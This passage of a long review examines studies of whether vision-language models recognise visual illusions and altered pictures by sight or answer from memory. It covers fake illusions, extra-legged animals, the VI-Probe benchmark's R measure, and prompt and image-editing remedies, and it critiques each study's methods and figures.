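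The study used only about ten pictures of each kind, one judge and no human participants. Shinozaki and colleagues set out to fix the last two problems.

### Separate questions about fact and appearance

Shinozaki and colleagues' set has 112 flat, abstract pictures of 14 illusions: 28 genuine, 28 fake and a control for each of these 56. Every illusion appears in two versions that differ slightly in angle or colour. For each picture, they asked one question about fact ("Which red circle is bigger?") and one about appearance ("Which red circle appears bigger?"), with three options each. A response counted as fully right only if both answers were right, which would happen one time in nine by random guessing.

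The 52 human participants answered the same questions about a subset of the pictures. The table shows how often models got both answers right without a worked example.

| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Control for the genuine illusion | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Fake illusion | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Control for the fake illusion | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

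For the human figures, the researchers used the most common answer to each question rather than an average over participants, so 62.5% means that the majority was right about both fact and appearance for 10 of 16 genuine illusions. All the human errors were about fact, and many involved colours. The majority couldn't be wrong about appearance, because the researchers had discarded the one illusion that failed to fool most people.

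GPT-4o seems to do better than people on genuine illusions. Two LLaVA-NeXT models got at most 10.7% fully right at this stage, so the researchers did not test them further.

The models' results on fake illusions and their controls include only pictures whose genuine counterpart the model had got fully right. This leaves 21 of the 28 fakes for GPT-4o, which got three fully right, and 17 for Claude 3.5, which got none fully right. The restriction suits a test of whether models succeed on genuine illusions by looking at them. But if a model was answering from memory, the restriction also selects the illusions it remembered best, so recall could look more common than it would over all 28. People's results include every fake in their selection, but this difference is harmless because the majority got every one right.

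GPT-4o correctly described how the picture looks but got the facts wrong on 17 of its 21 fakes, and Claude did the same on 16 of its 17. Shown an Ebbinghaus figure whose left circle really was larger, a model would answer that the left circle appears bigger but that both are the same size, which is the textbook description of the genuine figure. Giving the model a worked example, or telling it to evaluate its own answers in stages, made little difference. The best score on fakes under any of these prompts was 21.4%, or three pictures out of 14.

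### Recall or a habit of answering "same"

The controls for the fakes keep the real difference and remove the inducers. GPT-4o got 11 of 21 controls fully right, against three of 21 fakes. The inducers in a fake illusion suggest the correct answer, so they would have helped GPT-4o if they had shifted its judgement as they shift a person's. Instead they made it do worse, as one would expect if they led the model to recognise the figure and repeat the usual answer to the real illusion.

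Recall of a particular figure explains Claude's errors less well. Claude got none of the fakes right and only two of their 17 controls, so the inducers hardly mattered. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that models may have a bias towards answering that two things are the same. This bias would produce wrong answers on fakes and their controls, where the things compared usually differ, and right answers on genuine illusions, where they are usually equal. Claude's answers about fact fit this well, as it also got all 28 controls of genuine illusions right.

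But Claude was right about how the picture appears for all 17 of those controls, so a bias toward the word "same" can't alone explain its errors. The pictures had no inducers, so it must have detected the difference. Poor resolution therefore can't explain why it answered "same" when the question was about fact.

The instructions may be partly responsible. The model was asked to judge the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which suggests that fact and appearance will differ. A model that drew that inference would describe even a plain picture as an illusion. Claude did this in the other direction too. For seven of the 28 controls of genuine illusions, it was right about the facts but reported an appearance that most people didn't see. If the wording is the cause, Claude was still answering from knowledge about illusions, but it was prompted to do so by the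 instructions rather than the figure.

### Animals with an extra leg

Illusions are poorly suited to separating these explanations because the textbook answer is so often "same", a problem that other familiar subjects don't have. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos (adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, for example), national flags, the starting positions of chess and its Chinese relative xiangqi, and the grids of board games. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

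The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table gives their average results on the altered ones.

| Altered picture | Correct count | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
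| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |

These errors are much more informative than a wrong answer of "same". A model that was just bad at counting would sometimes count three or six legs on a five-legged dog, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number for every animal. Moondream, a tiny open model that counts by marking the position of each item, got 74% of the animals right, so the pictures weren't too difficult for a machine. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, reached 85% on the chess and xiangqi pieces but only 5% on the animals.

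Their test on illusions is weaker evidence. It used yes-or-no questions about original and altered versions of six classic figures. The five models averaged 78.0% on the originals and 23.7% on the altered versions. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern most clearly, scoring 92.2% and 5.1%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered versions, scoring 42.7% and 65.9%. The test had no controls without inducers, so a habit of answering "yes" could account for much of GPT-4.1's result. Claude's result may come from the inducers or from a habit of answering "no".

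Several further experiments support the idea that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. Across all picture types, removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%, though some of that gain may be because counting is easier without a background. Adding a title such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion" at the top of the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Ullman saw a similar but stronger effect when telling models that a picture showed an illusion.

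Recall explains other results less well. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The grids were new, so models could not have memorized the answers. Models were right about the odd cell only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. An expectation picked up from the picture can therefore produce the same kind of mistake as one learned in training.

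The team also gave two models a four-legged and a five-legged example, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 10% to 61%, though "five" is an easy guess for a mammal after such a hint. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but most of its other answers were also wrong, and its accuracy reached only 8%. It seems to have had trouble counting the legs as well as a strong expectation about them.

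### Puzzles made too easy

Language models make a similar mistake without pictures. Ullman points to *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) and to a well-known puzzle about a farmer who has to take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river. The boat can't hold them all, and the farmer can't leave the wolf alone with the sheep or the sheep alone with the cabbage, so the solution takes several trips, including one that brings the sheep back. If the boat is big enough for all three, the farmer only has to cross once, but many language models treated this version like the original.

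The altered puzzle gives the model everything it needs in words, so there is no vision encoder to lose a detail before it reaches the language model. Familiarity can therefore lead a model to the wrong answer even when it has received the relevant fact clearly, and failure on a fake illusion doesn't necessarily mean that the model misperceived the picture.

The two failures may have different causes. The model receives a statement about the size of the boat intact, but it may not receive a small difference between two circles. Giving the classic solution to the puzzle may also be reasonable, because people who mention a farmer, a wolf and a cabbage nearly always want that solution, and the user may have misremembered the puzzle. It is harder to excuse a wrong answer this way when the question is how many legs a five-legged dog has.

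### People also answer at a glance

Ullman concedes that people might do the same thing, since someone who knows the checker-shadow illusion might glance at a fake version and say "oh I know this one". He replies that on a closer look this person would feel misled, but in a way unrelated to how the picture looked to them. He also doubts that anyone would want to build this habit into an artificial system.

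Some evidence supports the objection. Vo and colleagues showed their animal pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds, then gave them unlimited time to answer. The table covers only the altered animals.

| Viewing time | Correct count | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |

When people had a fifth of a second to look, they gave the usual number about a third of the time. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a brief look yields a noisier measurement. But even with the briefest look, people did far better than the models, which gave the usual number 94% of the time.

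Models have no obvious equivalent of looking at a picture for longer. Larger pictures barely helped, and asking the models to double-check their answers added only 2.7 points. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning to about 40%, then fell. This pattern is hard to interpret because the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest on the questions that were hardest for them.

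The objection is fair about first impressions, but people correct theirs within a second or two, and these models mostly did not. The objection remains partly untested for illusions because the timed experiment used animals and Shinozaki and colleagues didn't ask their participants which figures they already knew. A vision scientist who has to answer quickly about a fake Ebbinghaus figure might do worse than someone unfamiliar with the subject.

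### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a test of 2026 models on the pictures from Ullman or from Shinozaki and colleagues. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the counting test. It uses 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, including a rabbit with four ears and a giraffe with five heads. The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on four-option questions, and switched reasoning off for the main test.

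On average, the models got 91.6% of the normal pictures right and 49.5% of the altered ones. People got 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best model score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, compared with the roughly one third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

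These scores are far higher than the earlier models' 2% on animals, but the pictures are different, and a giraffe's four extra heads are easier to notice than a dog's extra leg. The models still scored 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves, so the answer options aren't the main reason for the higher scores. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary miscounting, since accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two but only 20% when it was seven or more.

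Alzahrani and colleagues also checked whether the question's wording prompts the usual answer, as it may have done with the café wall lines. Replacing words like "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing, so in counting, at least, the usual answer comes from recognising the subject in the picture. A warning that some images might be altered raised the average to only 53.8%. Turning on reasoning added 3.8 points in four open models, but the team didn't try it with GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so the figures may understate what those two can do.

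The effect of model size has become less clear. Among the open models that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger ones gave the usual answer more often. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 68% of the time and the 7-billion version 53%. Vo and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more biased. In the newer test, however, larger models did better on altered pictures in every open family except Gemma 3. Larger models may expect the usual answer more strongly because they know more, but may also be better able to overrule that expectation, and the balance could well differ between model families.

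Altering a picture lowers accuracy in some cases but not others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers matched the expected count. On industrial pictures, it scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). Perhaps models have weaker priors about machine parts than about dogs.

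Most of the recent evidence on fake illusions comes from a 2026 competition based on the pictures of Sun and colleagues, who gradually alter famous figures. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash models, without extra tools, were nearly perfect on the originals and well below chance on the altered figures. They attribute this to the training data, since almost every picture online that looks like an illusion is one. This explanation is plausible, and adding fakes to the training set could test it. But the right answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered figure, so a model inclined to say "yes" would produce the same result. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason.

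Models can do much better with help. With none, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 63% right on a small sample of the competition's pictures. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited each picture before the model saw it. For the Ebbinghaus figure, a program removed everything except the orange circles, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so that a difference in size showed up as a ring. With these edits, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers, accuracy on the full set reached 98.6% for originals and 82.4% for altered figures. The entries that *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026) lists for the same competition reached at most 67.6% on altered figures.

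Zha and colleagues conclude that their editing separates what the model sees from what it remembers. It may do that, but it also makes the comparison much easier, so we would expect the same improvement if Claude had simply struggled to see small differences. Their prompts also steer the answer. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they told Claude to answer "equal" unless the difference was "truly dramatic". Poor resolution is an unlikely explanation for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, given its results on Watanabe's controls.

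## Tests that change the picture by degrees

Fake illusions like Ullman's contain one fixed difference, which a model either reports or misses. Varying the difference across a series of pictures can also show how large it has to be before the model's answer changes. A model with poor resolution should report large differences and miss small ones, while a model that recites a stored answer should give the same answer at every size. Sun and colleagues built their test set, VI-Probe, to make this comparison. Their Ebbinghaus scores for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from one of the set's 27 illusions.

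### How VI-Probe works

Eleven of the illusions concern size or length, seven concern colour or brightness, and nine concern whether lines are straight, parallel or aligned. The team prepared the test in five steps:

1. They varied features of each classic figure that don't affect the answer, such as the colours in a size illusion. This gave 290 *original* pictures, about 11 per illusion.
2. From every original they made ten *altered* pictures with a real difference of varying size, for example two Müller-Lyer lines of unequal length.
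3. They made a matching control image for each of these pictures. A Müller-Lyer control is just two plain lines.
4. They drew hints, such as alignment marks or a measuring grid, over copies of the original and altered pictures.
5. They wrote two opposite questions for each picture, such as whether the lines are the same length and whether they are different in length.

The published dataset, *VI Probe*, contains 9,570 pictures. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and each had to write out its reasons before giving a final yes or no. People also judged some of the pictures so the team could mark the strength at which observers noticed a change about 95% of the time.

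The opposite questions catch models that favour one word, and Sun and colleagues calculate three scores from the pairs of answers:

- *Consistency* is the share of pictures for which the two answers are opposites, whether right or wrong.
- *Accuracy* is the share for which both answers are right.
- *Repetition* is the share for which the model gives the same word twice, so it equals 100% minus consistency.

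A coin toss would give 50% consistency, 25% accuracy and 50% repetition. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, repeated itself on 46.8% of the pictures, so it was hardly more consistent than a coin toss. GPT-5 was consistent on 92.3% of the pictures but accurate on only 61.2%. Its two answers were consistent but both wrong on 31.1%.

### Comparing the drop on illusions with the drop on controls

Altering a picture can lower accuracy even when there are no inducers, because detecting a small difference is harder than calling two equal lines equal. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the drop on illusions by the drop on controls:

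$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original control}}-A_{\text{altered control}}|}.$$

(They add 0.001 to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) GPT-5 got 91.72% of the originals right and 4.45% of the altered illusions, against 96.55% and 52.24% of the matching controls. This gives

$$R=\frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}=1.97.$$

Altering the picture lowered GPT-5's score by about twice as many points with the inducers as without them. Claude Opus 4.1's two drops were almost equal, at 40.4 and 39.8 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 8.3 points on illusions and 63.8 on controls.

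The last row of the table shows what a model would score if it answered "same" (or "straight" or "parallel") whatever the picture showed. This score is slightly idealised because two of the 27 questions ask about boundaries between regions.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
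| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 0.12 |
| Always "same" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models fail for different reasons. They think recall overrides what the model sees when R is well above 1, as in GPT-5, and competes with it when R is near 1, as in Claude Opus 4.1. They attribute the Qwen models' low R values to weak vision.

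### Could a habit of answering "same" explain the results?

GPT-5's scores on the illusions alone, 92% and 4%, are close to those of a model that always answers "same". The controls rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-5 always gives this answer, because it correctly answered "different" for about half of the altered controls. They don't rule this out for Qwen3-VL-32B, whose scores with and without inducers resemble those in the last row of the table.

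The last row also has an R of exactly 1, which Sun and colleagues interpret as competition between recall and sight. A model that could neither see the image nor recall illusions would get the same label.

A possibility that is harder to rule out is that a model answers "same" whenever it is unsure, and the inducers make it unsure simply by cluttering the picture. It might then do worse on altered illusions than on altered controls without recognising the illusions. A control with irrelevant clutter, such as random strokes in place of the arrowheads, would test this, but VI-Probe doesn't include one.

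Recall is the best explanation of GPT-5's results, and clutter is not a very convincing one. On Müller-Lyer pictures with unequal lines, GPT-5 scored 0.55 without the arrowheads and 0.01 with them, even though some of the differences in length were large. It also answered "same" every time when the team deleted the lines and left only the arrowheads. That result alone is weak evidence because the arrowheads still mark out two equal gaps, but GPT-5 also answered "same" for Ebbinghaus pictures without the orange circles, where nothing comparable remains.

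The inducer-only test is less useful for ruling out recall. Every Claude and Qwen model scored 0.00 on Ebbinghaus inducers, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of weaker stored answers. But one of those models, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1.00 on the original Ebbinghaus pictures and 0.00 on the altered ones, as did GPT-5. A model that noticed the missing circles could reasonably answer "no" to both questions, which would also earn 0.00.

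None of the 15 models averaged more than 48.4% over the original and altered illusions, though such averages can hide opposite errors. Random answers would average 25% under this scoring. Answering "same" every time, without looking at the pictures, would average 50%, more than any model scored. Some of the models' shortfall comes from contradictory answers, which a fixed answer avoids, so their answers may still depend on the pictures to some degree.

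### The same R can come from opposite behaviour

R is small whenever a model scores about the same on original and altered illusions, whatever the reason. GPT-5-Nano got slightly under half of both right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got few of either right, so its accuracy could not fall much from the originals. Sun and colleagues describe that model's decline as nearly identical on illusions and controls, but an identical decline would give an R of 1, and the model's R is 0.13.

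Weak vision doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results very well either. On Müller-Lyer pictures with equal lines, it scored 1.00 without the arrowheads and 0.00 with them. It also scored 0.01 when the lines really were different, though it should have done well there if the arrowheads had merely made it call the lines different. Most likely, the arrowheads led it to answer both questions with the same word, so these scores reveal little about how well it compares lengths.

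R also discards the direction of the change. Sun and colleagues report separate results for the size illusions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 got 26.45% of the originals right and 72.31% of the altered pictures. Its scores on the controls were 90.91% and 78.10%. For these illusions alone,

$$R=\frac{|26.45-72.31|}{|90.91-78.10|}=\frac{45.86}{12.81}=3.58.$$

GPT-5's R for the same illusions is 2.40. Haiku therefore looks even more dependent on recall than GPT-5 by this measure, although it made the opposite errors and did best where the textbook answer was wrong. Haiku's R over all 27 illusions is only 0.23 because it did better on originals than on altered pictures for colour and orientation, and the opposing differences nearly cancel out. R is similarly misleading for the older GPT-4o-mini, which has an R of 1.15 on size illusions despite scoring 19.8% on originals and 66.9% on altered pictures.

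Haiku's errors on size illusions are fairly easy to interpret because, in the controls, it rarely called equal shapes different when they were shown without inducers. It therefore had no general habit of answering "different". Something about the inducers changed its answers, as it does for people.

### One explanation per model is too few

Averaging over 27 illusions also hides how a model's results differ from one illusion to another. Claude Opus 4.1 is the main example of recall competing with sight, but its results on the Müller-Lyer figure look like strong recall.

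| Model and illusion | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Müller-Lyer | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Müller-Lyer | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Ebbinghaus | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Müller-Lyer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Ebbinghaus | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

On the Müller-Lyer figure, R is about 8 for Opus and about 2.2 for GPT-5. Opus detected most of the differences between plain lines but missed nearly all of them when arrowheads were added. Its overall R of 1.01 probably comes from mixing famous figures, where it recites the answer, with others that it handles differently.

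Qwen3-VL-235B got nearly all the altered Müller-Lyer pictures right, but only a third when Sun and colleagues removed the arrowheads, so these helped it. Perhaps they mark the ends of the lines and make the lengths easier to compare. On the Ebbinghaus figure, however, the model behaved like GPT-5. Sun and colleagues rightly say that no single cause explains every model. Their results also suggest that no single cause explains every illusion in one model.

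They also conclude that more capable models rely more on recall. R rises with size across the GPT-5 models, from 0.12 for GPT-5-Nano to 1.24 for GPT-5-Mini and 1.97 for GPT-5. But in the previous generation, which was tested only on size illusions, the smaller Claude and GPT models had higher values than the larger ones. R can be high or low for several reasons, so neither pattern is strong evidence about recall.

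### Why would a larger change be harder to see?

Sun and colleagues report that in VI-Probe, GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength of the change increased, and that accuracy usually fell in other models too. This seems surprising, because a 50% difference between two plain lines should be easier to see than a 10% difference.

The explanation may lie in what "strength" means. Sun and colleagues describe it as how much they change the picture, in graded levels, with larger values meaning stronger changes. Their supplement defines the symbol only as "perturbation strength". The dataset *VI Probe* lists the ten levels as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The missing value, 1.0, would presumably leave the figure unchanged, so the numbers look like ratios. One line would be half as long as the other at 0.5 and one and a half times as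 long at 1.5. The smallest differences would then be in the middle of the scale.

On this reading, the lines become more alike between 0.5 and 0.9, so accuracy should fall, as reported. But accuracy should then recover between 1.1 and 1.5, so the ratios can't explain a steady fall over all ten levels. The analysis also refers to strengths of plus and minus 1.0, so it may use a different scale from the dataset.

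The figures reported for these curves are also inconsistent. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions is 0% to 5% at every strength, but also that the accuracy of OpenAI's leading models falls from 45–55% to 2–8%. They describe the gap between GPT-5's accuracy on controls and on illusions as constant at about 62 points, but the gap can't be that large where its control accuracy is only 25%. They interpret Opus's rise from 22% to 40% on altered illusions as a sign of competition between recall and sight. Until it is clear what the scale measures, the shape of these curves is weak evidence for any mechanism.

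Comparing an illusion with its control at the same strength avoids this problem, because both contain the same change. Sun and colleagues find that at strengths where people reliably notice the change, most models fail on the illusions but remain reasonably accurate on the controls. Because people can see the change at these strengths, it is not too subtle for a fair test.

If the strengths are ratios, the dataset would also allow a better test than R. The line with tails would be longer in half of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures, which adds to the illusion, and shorter in the other half, which works against it. A model that recites "same" should fail on both halves. A model whose judgement shifts with the arrowheads should do well on the first half and badly on small changes in the second, where the real difference and the illusion roughly cancel out. The averages combine the two halves,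 which hides this difference.

### Hints drawn on the picture

Sun and colleagues tried two remedies on the size illusions. One was to draw alignment marks or a measuring grid over the picture, as a person might do to check whether two lines are equal. The marks and grids raised accuracy on original pictures in 13 of the 15 models and lowered it on altered pictures in 13 of the 15. Across all the models, accuracy rose by an average of 6.1 points on the originals and fell by an average of 5.4 points on the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the most on altered pictures, falling from 41.1% to 23.2%.

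The hints are measuring aids, so they should have helped with both kinds of picture. Sun and colleagues suggest that they act as cues that complete a familiar pattern and so strengthen recall. This is plausible. Textbooks often draw guide lines over an illusion to prove that the lines are equal, so a grid could make the picture look more like a standard demonstration. But VI-Probe has no controls with hints, so it doesn't test whether hints would also make models call plain unequal lines equal. If they did, recall of the illusion wouldn't be the reason.

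### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

The second remedy was to instruct the model to judge only by what is visible. The model was told to "set aside world knowledge and assumptions", consider first that the two things are equal and then that they are not, and choose the option that fits the picture better.

The instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions from 1.98% to 65.95%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 98.35% to 14.05%. The table gives rounded scores for the size illusions before and after the instruction.

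| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% → 14% | 2% → 66% | 100% → 100% | 60% → 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% → 54% | 30% → 52% | 97% → 96% | 68% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 59% | 23% → 51% | 100% → 95% | 51% → 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94% → 65% | 2% → 23% | 100% → 100% | 16% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12% → 38% | 17% → 31% | 84% → 99% | 7% → 12% |

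Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch between two modes, retrieving a stored answer and analysing the picture. They take the 66% as proof that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory.

If GPT-5 had examined the pictures more carefully, though, its score on the originals should have stayed high, because the lines in those pictures are equal and it called plain equal lines equal every time, with or without the instruction. Instead it failed on 86% of the originals. Unless many of its paired answers contradicted each other, it called equal things different at least as often as it called unequal things different. Its 66% on altered pictures is therefore poor evidence that it had started to compare sizes accurately.

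A general switch to answering "different" doesn't fit either, since GPT-5 would then have lost its perfect score on the original controls. The change affected only pictures with inducers. GPT-5 may still have recognised the figures and, after being told to distrust what it knows, given the opposite of the textbook answer. The wording encourages this, much as the wording used by Shinozaki and colleagues suggested that fact and appearance would differ. Or GPT-5 may have stopped reciting the textbook answer and judged the picture, with the inducers shifting its judgement as they shift a person's. Both explanations predict a low score on the originals. Separating the altered pictures by the direction of the change could help to decide between them, as could instructions that differ by one step at a time, like Watanabe's.

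In most other models, the instruction also led to more errors on originals and fewer on altered pictures. Averaged over all 15 models, accuracy fell by 14 points on originals and rose by 19 on altered pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its lack of strong stored answers. It may also have improved because it repeated itself less, since giving the same word twice counts as wrong on every picture.

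The controls give the clearest sign that an instruction can make a model examine a picture more closely. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B went from 16% to 56% on altered controls and still got every original control right. The instruction added nothing to the picture, so poor resolution can't explain all of the model's earlier failures. GPT-5-Mini went from 33% to 58% on altered controls and lost only three points on the original ones. For Qwen3-VL-32B at least, a bias against answering "different" partly explains the apparently weak vision in the first table.

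### The DataCV challenge

If inducers trigger the wrong answer, removing them before the model sees the picture might prevent it. Several teams tried versions of this in the DataCV Workshop (2026) competition, which was based on VI-Probe's pictures and held alongside CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The organisers included Mingyang Li from the VI-Probe team and Wenjin Hou, whose team wrote the benchmark on illusions and anomalies. Entrants could write prompts, edit pictures or give models tools, but could not train a model.

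Task I consisted of yes-or-no questions about classic illusions, and Task II consisted of multiple-choice questions about illusions and anomalies in realistic pictures. Wang and Wang entered both with a system that guided a model through the use of tools. The Task I score was the average of accuracy on the original pictures and accuracy on the altered ones. Task I used only one question per picture, so its scores are easier to raise than VI-Probe's.

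Zha and colleagues scored 90.48% on the 630 test pictures, 0.47 points behind the winner. They report second place, though the DataCV Workshop's list of papers also shows a silver medal in Task I for *Beyond Shortcuts*. Zha and colleagues' program used keywords in the question, such as "length" or "parallel", to choose an edit before Claude Opus 4.6 answered.

| Type of illusion | Test pictures | Typical edit | What the model then judges |
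|---|---|---|---|
| Size (Ebbinghaus, Ponzo) | 150 | isolate the shapes and lay one over the other | whether a ring shows |
| Müller-Lyer | 120 | usually none | whether the lines differ dramatically |
| Colour contrast | 120 | cut out the two samples and put them side by side on grey | whether their colours differ |
| Straight lines that look bent (Hering) | 120 | keep only the red lines and add a blue grid | whether the lines follow the grid |
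| Café wall | 60 | add ten vertical red lines | whether the gaps stay constant |
| Poggendorff, a slanted line that passes behind a bar | 30 | extend the visible part across the bar | whether it meets the other part |
| Kanizsa, with edges that nobody drew | 30 | increase contrast and sharpness | whether a real boundary exists |

Some of these edits remove the inducers, while others leave them in place and add something to compare against. The team showed examples to Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, asked for ways to weaken each illusion, and then had Claude choose among the suggestions. About 60% of the final methods came directly from the models, so the models could evidently describe how to check a figure that they tended to misjudge.

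The edits and prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts. On the full test set, a simple version of the system scored 56.7%. Better edits raised this to 73.1%, and new prompts with a majority vote over five answers raised it to 90.5%. In a separate comparison, five votes added only 3.4 points over one, so the prompts probably accounted for most of the last gain. But the effects of the prompts and edits can't be fully separated, because many prompts explain how to read what the program has drawn. These explanations may also be why reference lines helped here while VI-Probe's hints hurt performance on altered pictures. Sun and colleagues drew the marks on size illusions, whereas Zha and colleagues used them mainly for straightness and alignment and told the model what to look for.

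Zha and colleagues also report 98.41% on a sample of 63 pictures, against 62.75% for Claude Opus 4.6 with no help. This comparison is uncertain because the baselines may have been tested on a different set. The 98.41% is 62 pictures out of 63, but the scores for unaided Claude and the other baselines all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 51. The sample was also easier than the full test, since the simple version of the system scored 77.8% on it. The method's 90.48% on the full test is the better measure of its performance.

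The rules of the competition left the final judgement to the model, and Zha and colleagues describe their edits as qualitative aids, not measurements. But in the Poggendorff pictures, the program fits a straight line to the red pixels by least squares and draws its continuation, so Claude only has to say whether two lines meet. The whole system is grounded by the usual test, because the final answer depends on the picture, but the program has done much of the comparing. This is useful to anyone who needs correct answers, as long as the keywords identify the right edit.

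## Asking how a picture looks and how it is

The programs in the DataCV entries weakened or removed the illusion so that a model could get the facts right. They can't show whether a model has anything like the impression that people keep even when they know the facts. In a study from November 2026, Watanabe, who also led the PredNet work on the rotating snakes, kept the pictures the same and varied the question. The study asked each model about every picture in eight wordings, seven about how it looks and one about how it is.

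Psychologists have long asked people both kinds of question. *Development of size constancy in children*, a review of experiments on matching sizes at a distance, lists four studies that asked for both an object's objective size and its apparent size. Shinozaki and colleagues had already asked models about both fact and appearance, but they used only one set of instructions for each.

### The pictures and the wordings

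Watanabe wrote code that drew 25 illusions from scratch. Eleven are geometric figures such as the Müller-Lyer, and the others concern lightness, colour, depth, motion in still pictures, and illusory edges. Each illusion has a genuine form, a reversed form and a control image. Each of these has four versions with different colours, sizes and positions, for 300 pictures in total.

For 13 of the illusions, the question is which of two things is longer, lighter and so on. The other 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether some lines look parallel. A yes-or-no illusion can't be switched from one side to the other, so its "reversed" version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

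The table gives the eight wordings for a Müller-Lyer figure with the arrow tails on the top line.

| Wording | Information in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | the bottom line is slightly longer | which line looks longer? |
| Neutral | none | which line looks longer? |
| Warning | don't be fooled by appearances | which line looks longer? |
| Physical fact | none | which line is actually longer? |
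| Illusion | this is an illusion | which line looks longer? |
| Kind | this is an illusion of length | which line looks longer? |
| Name | this is the Müller-Lyer illusion | which line looks longer? |
| Truth | the two lines are the same length | which line looks longer? |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each had to answer with one word: top, bottom or same. Each model ran with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) off and on. With thinking on, a model could still answer without thinking first. Haiku used thinking in 99% of calls and Sonnet in 31%.

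Each wording had three paraphrases, and each model received every combination 16 times. That gives 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in total. The results are less certain than they may seem from this total. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but the evidence about illusions in general comes from 25 figures.

### Separating the inducers from a habit of saying "top"

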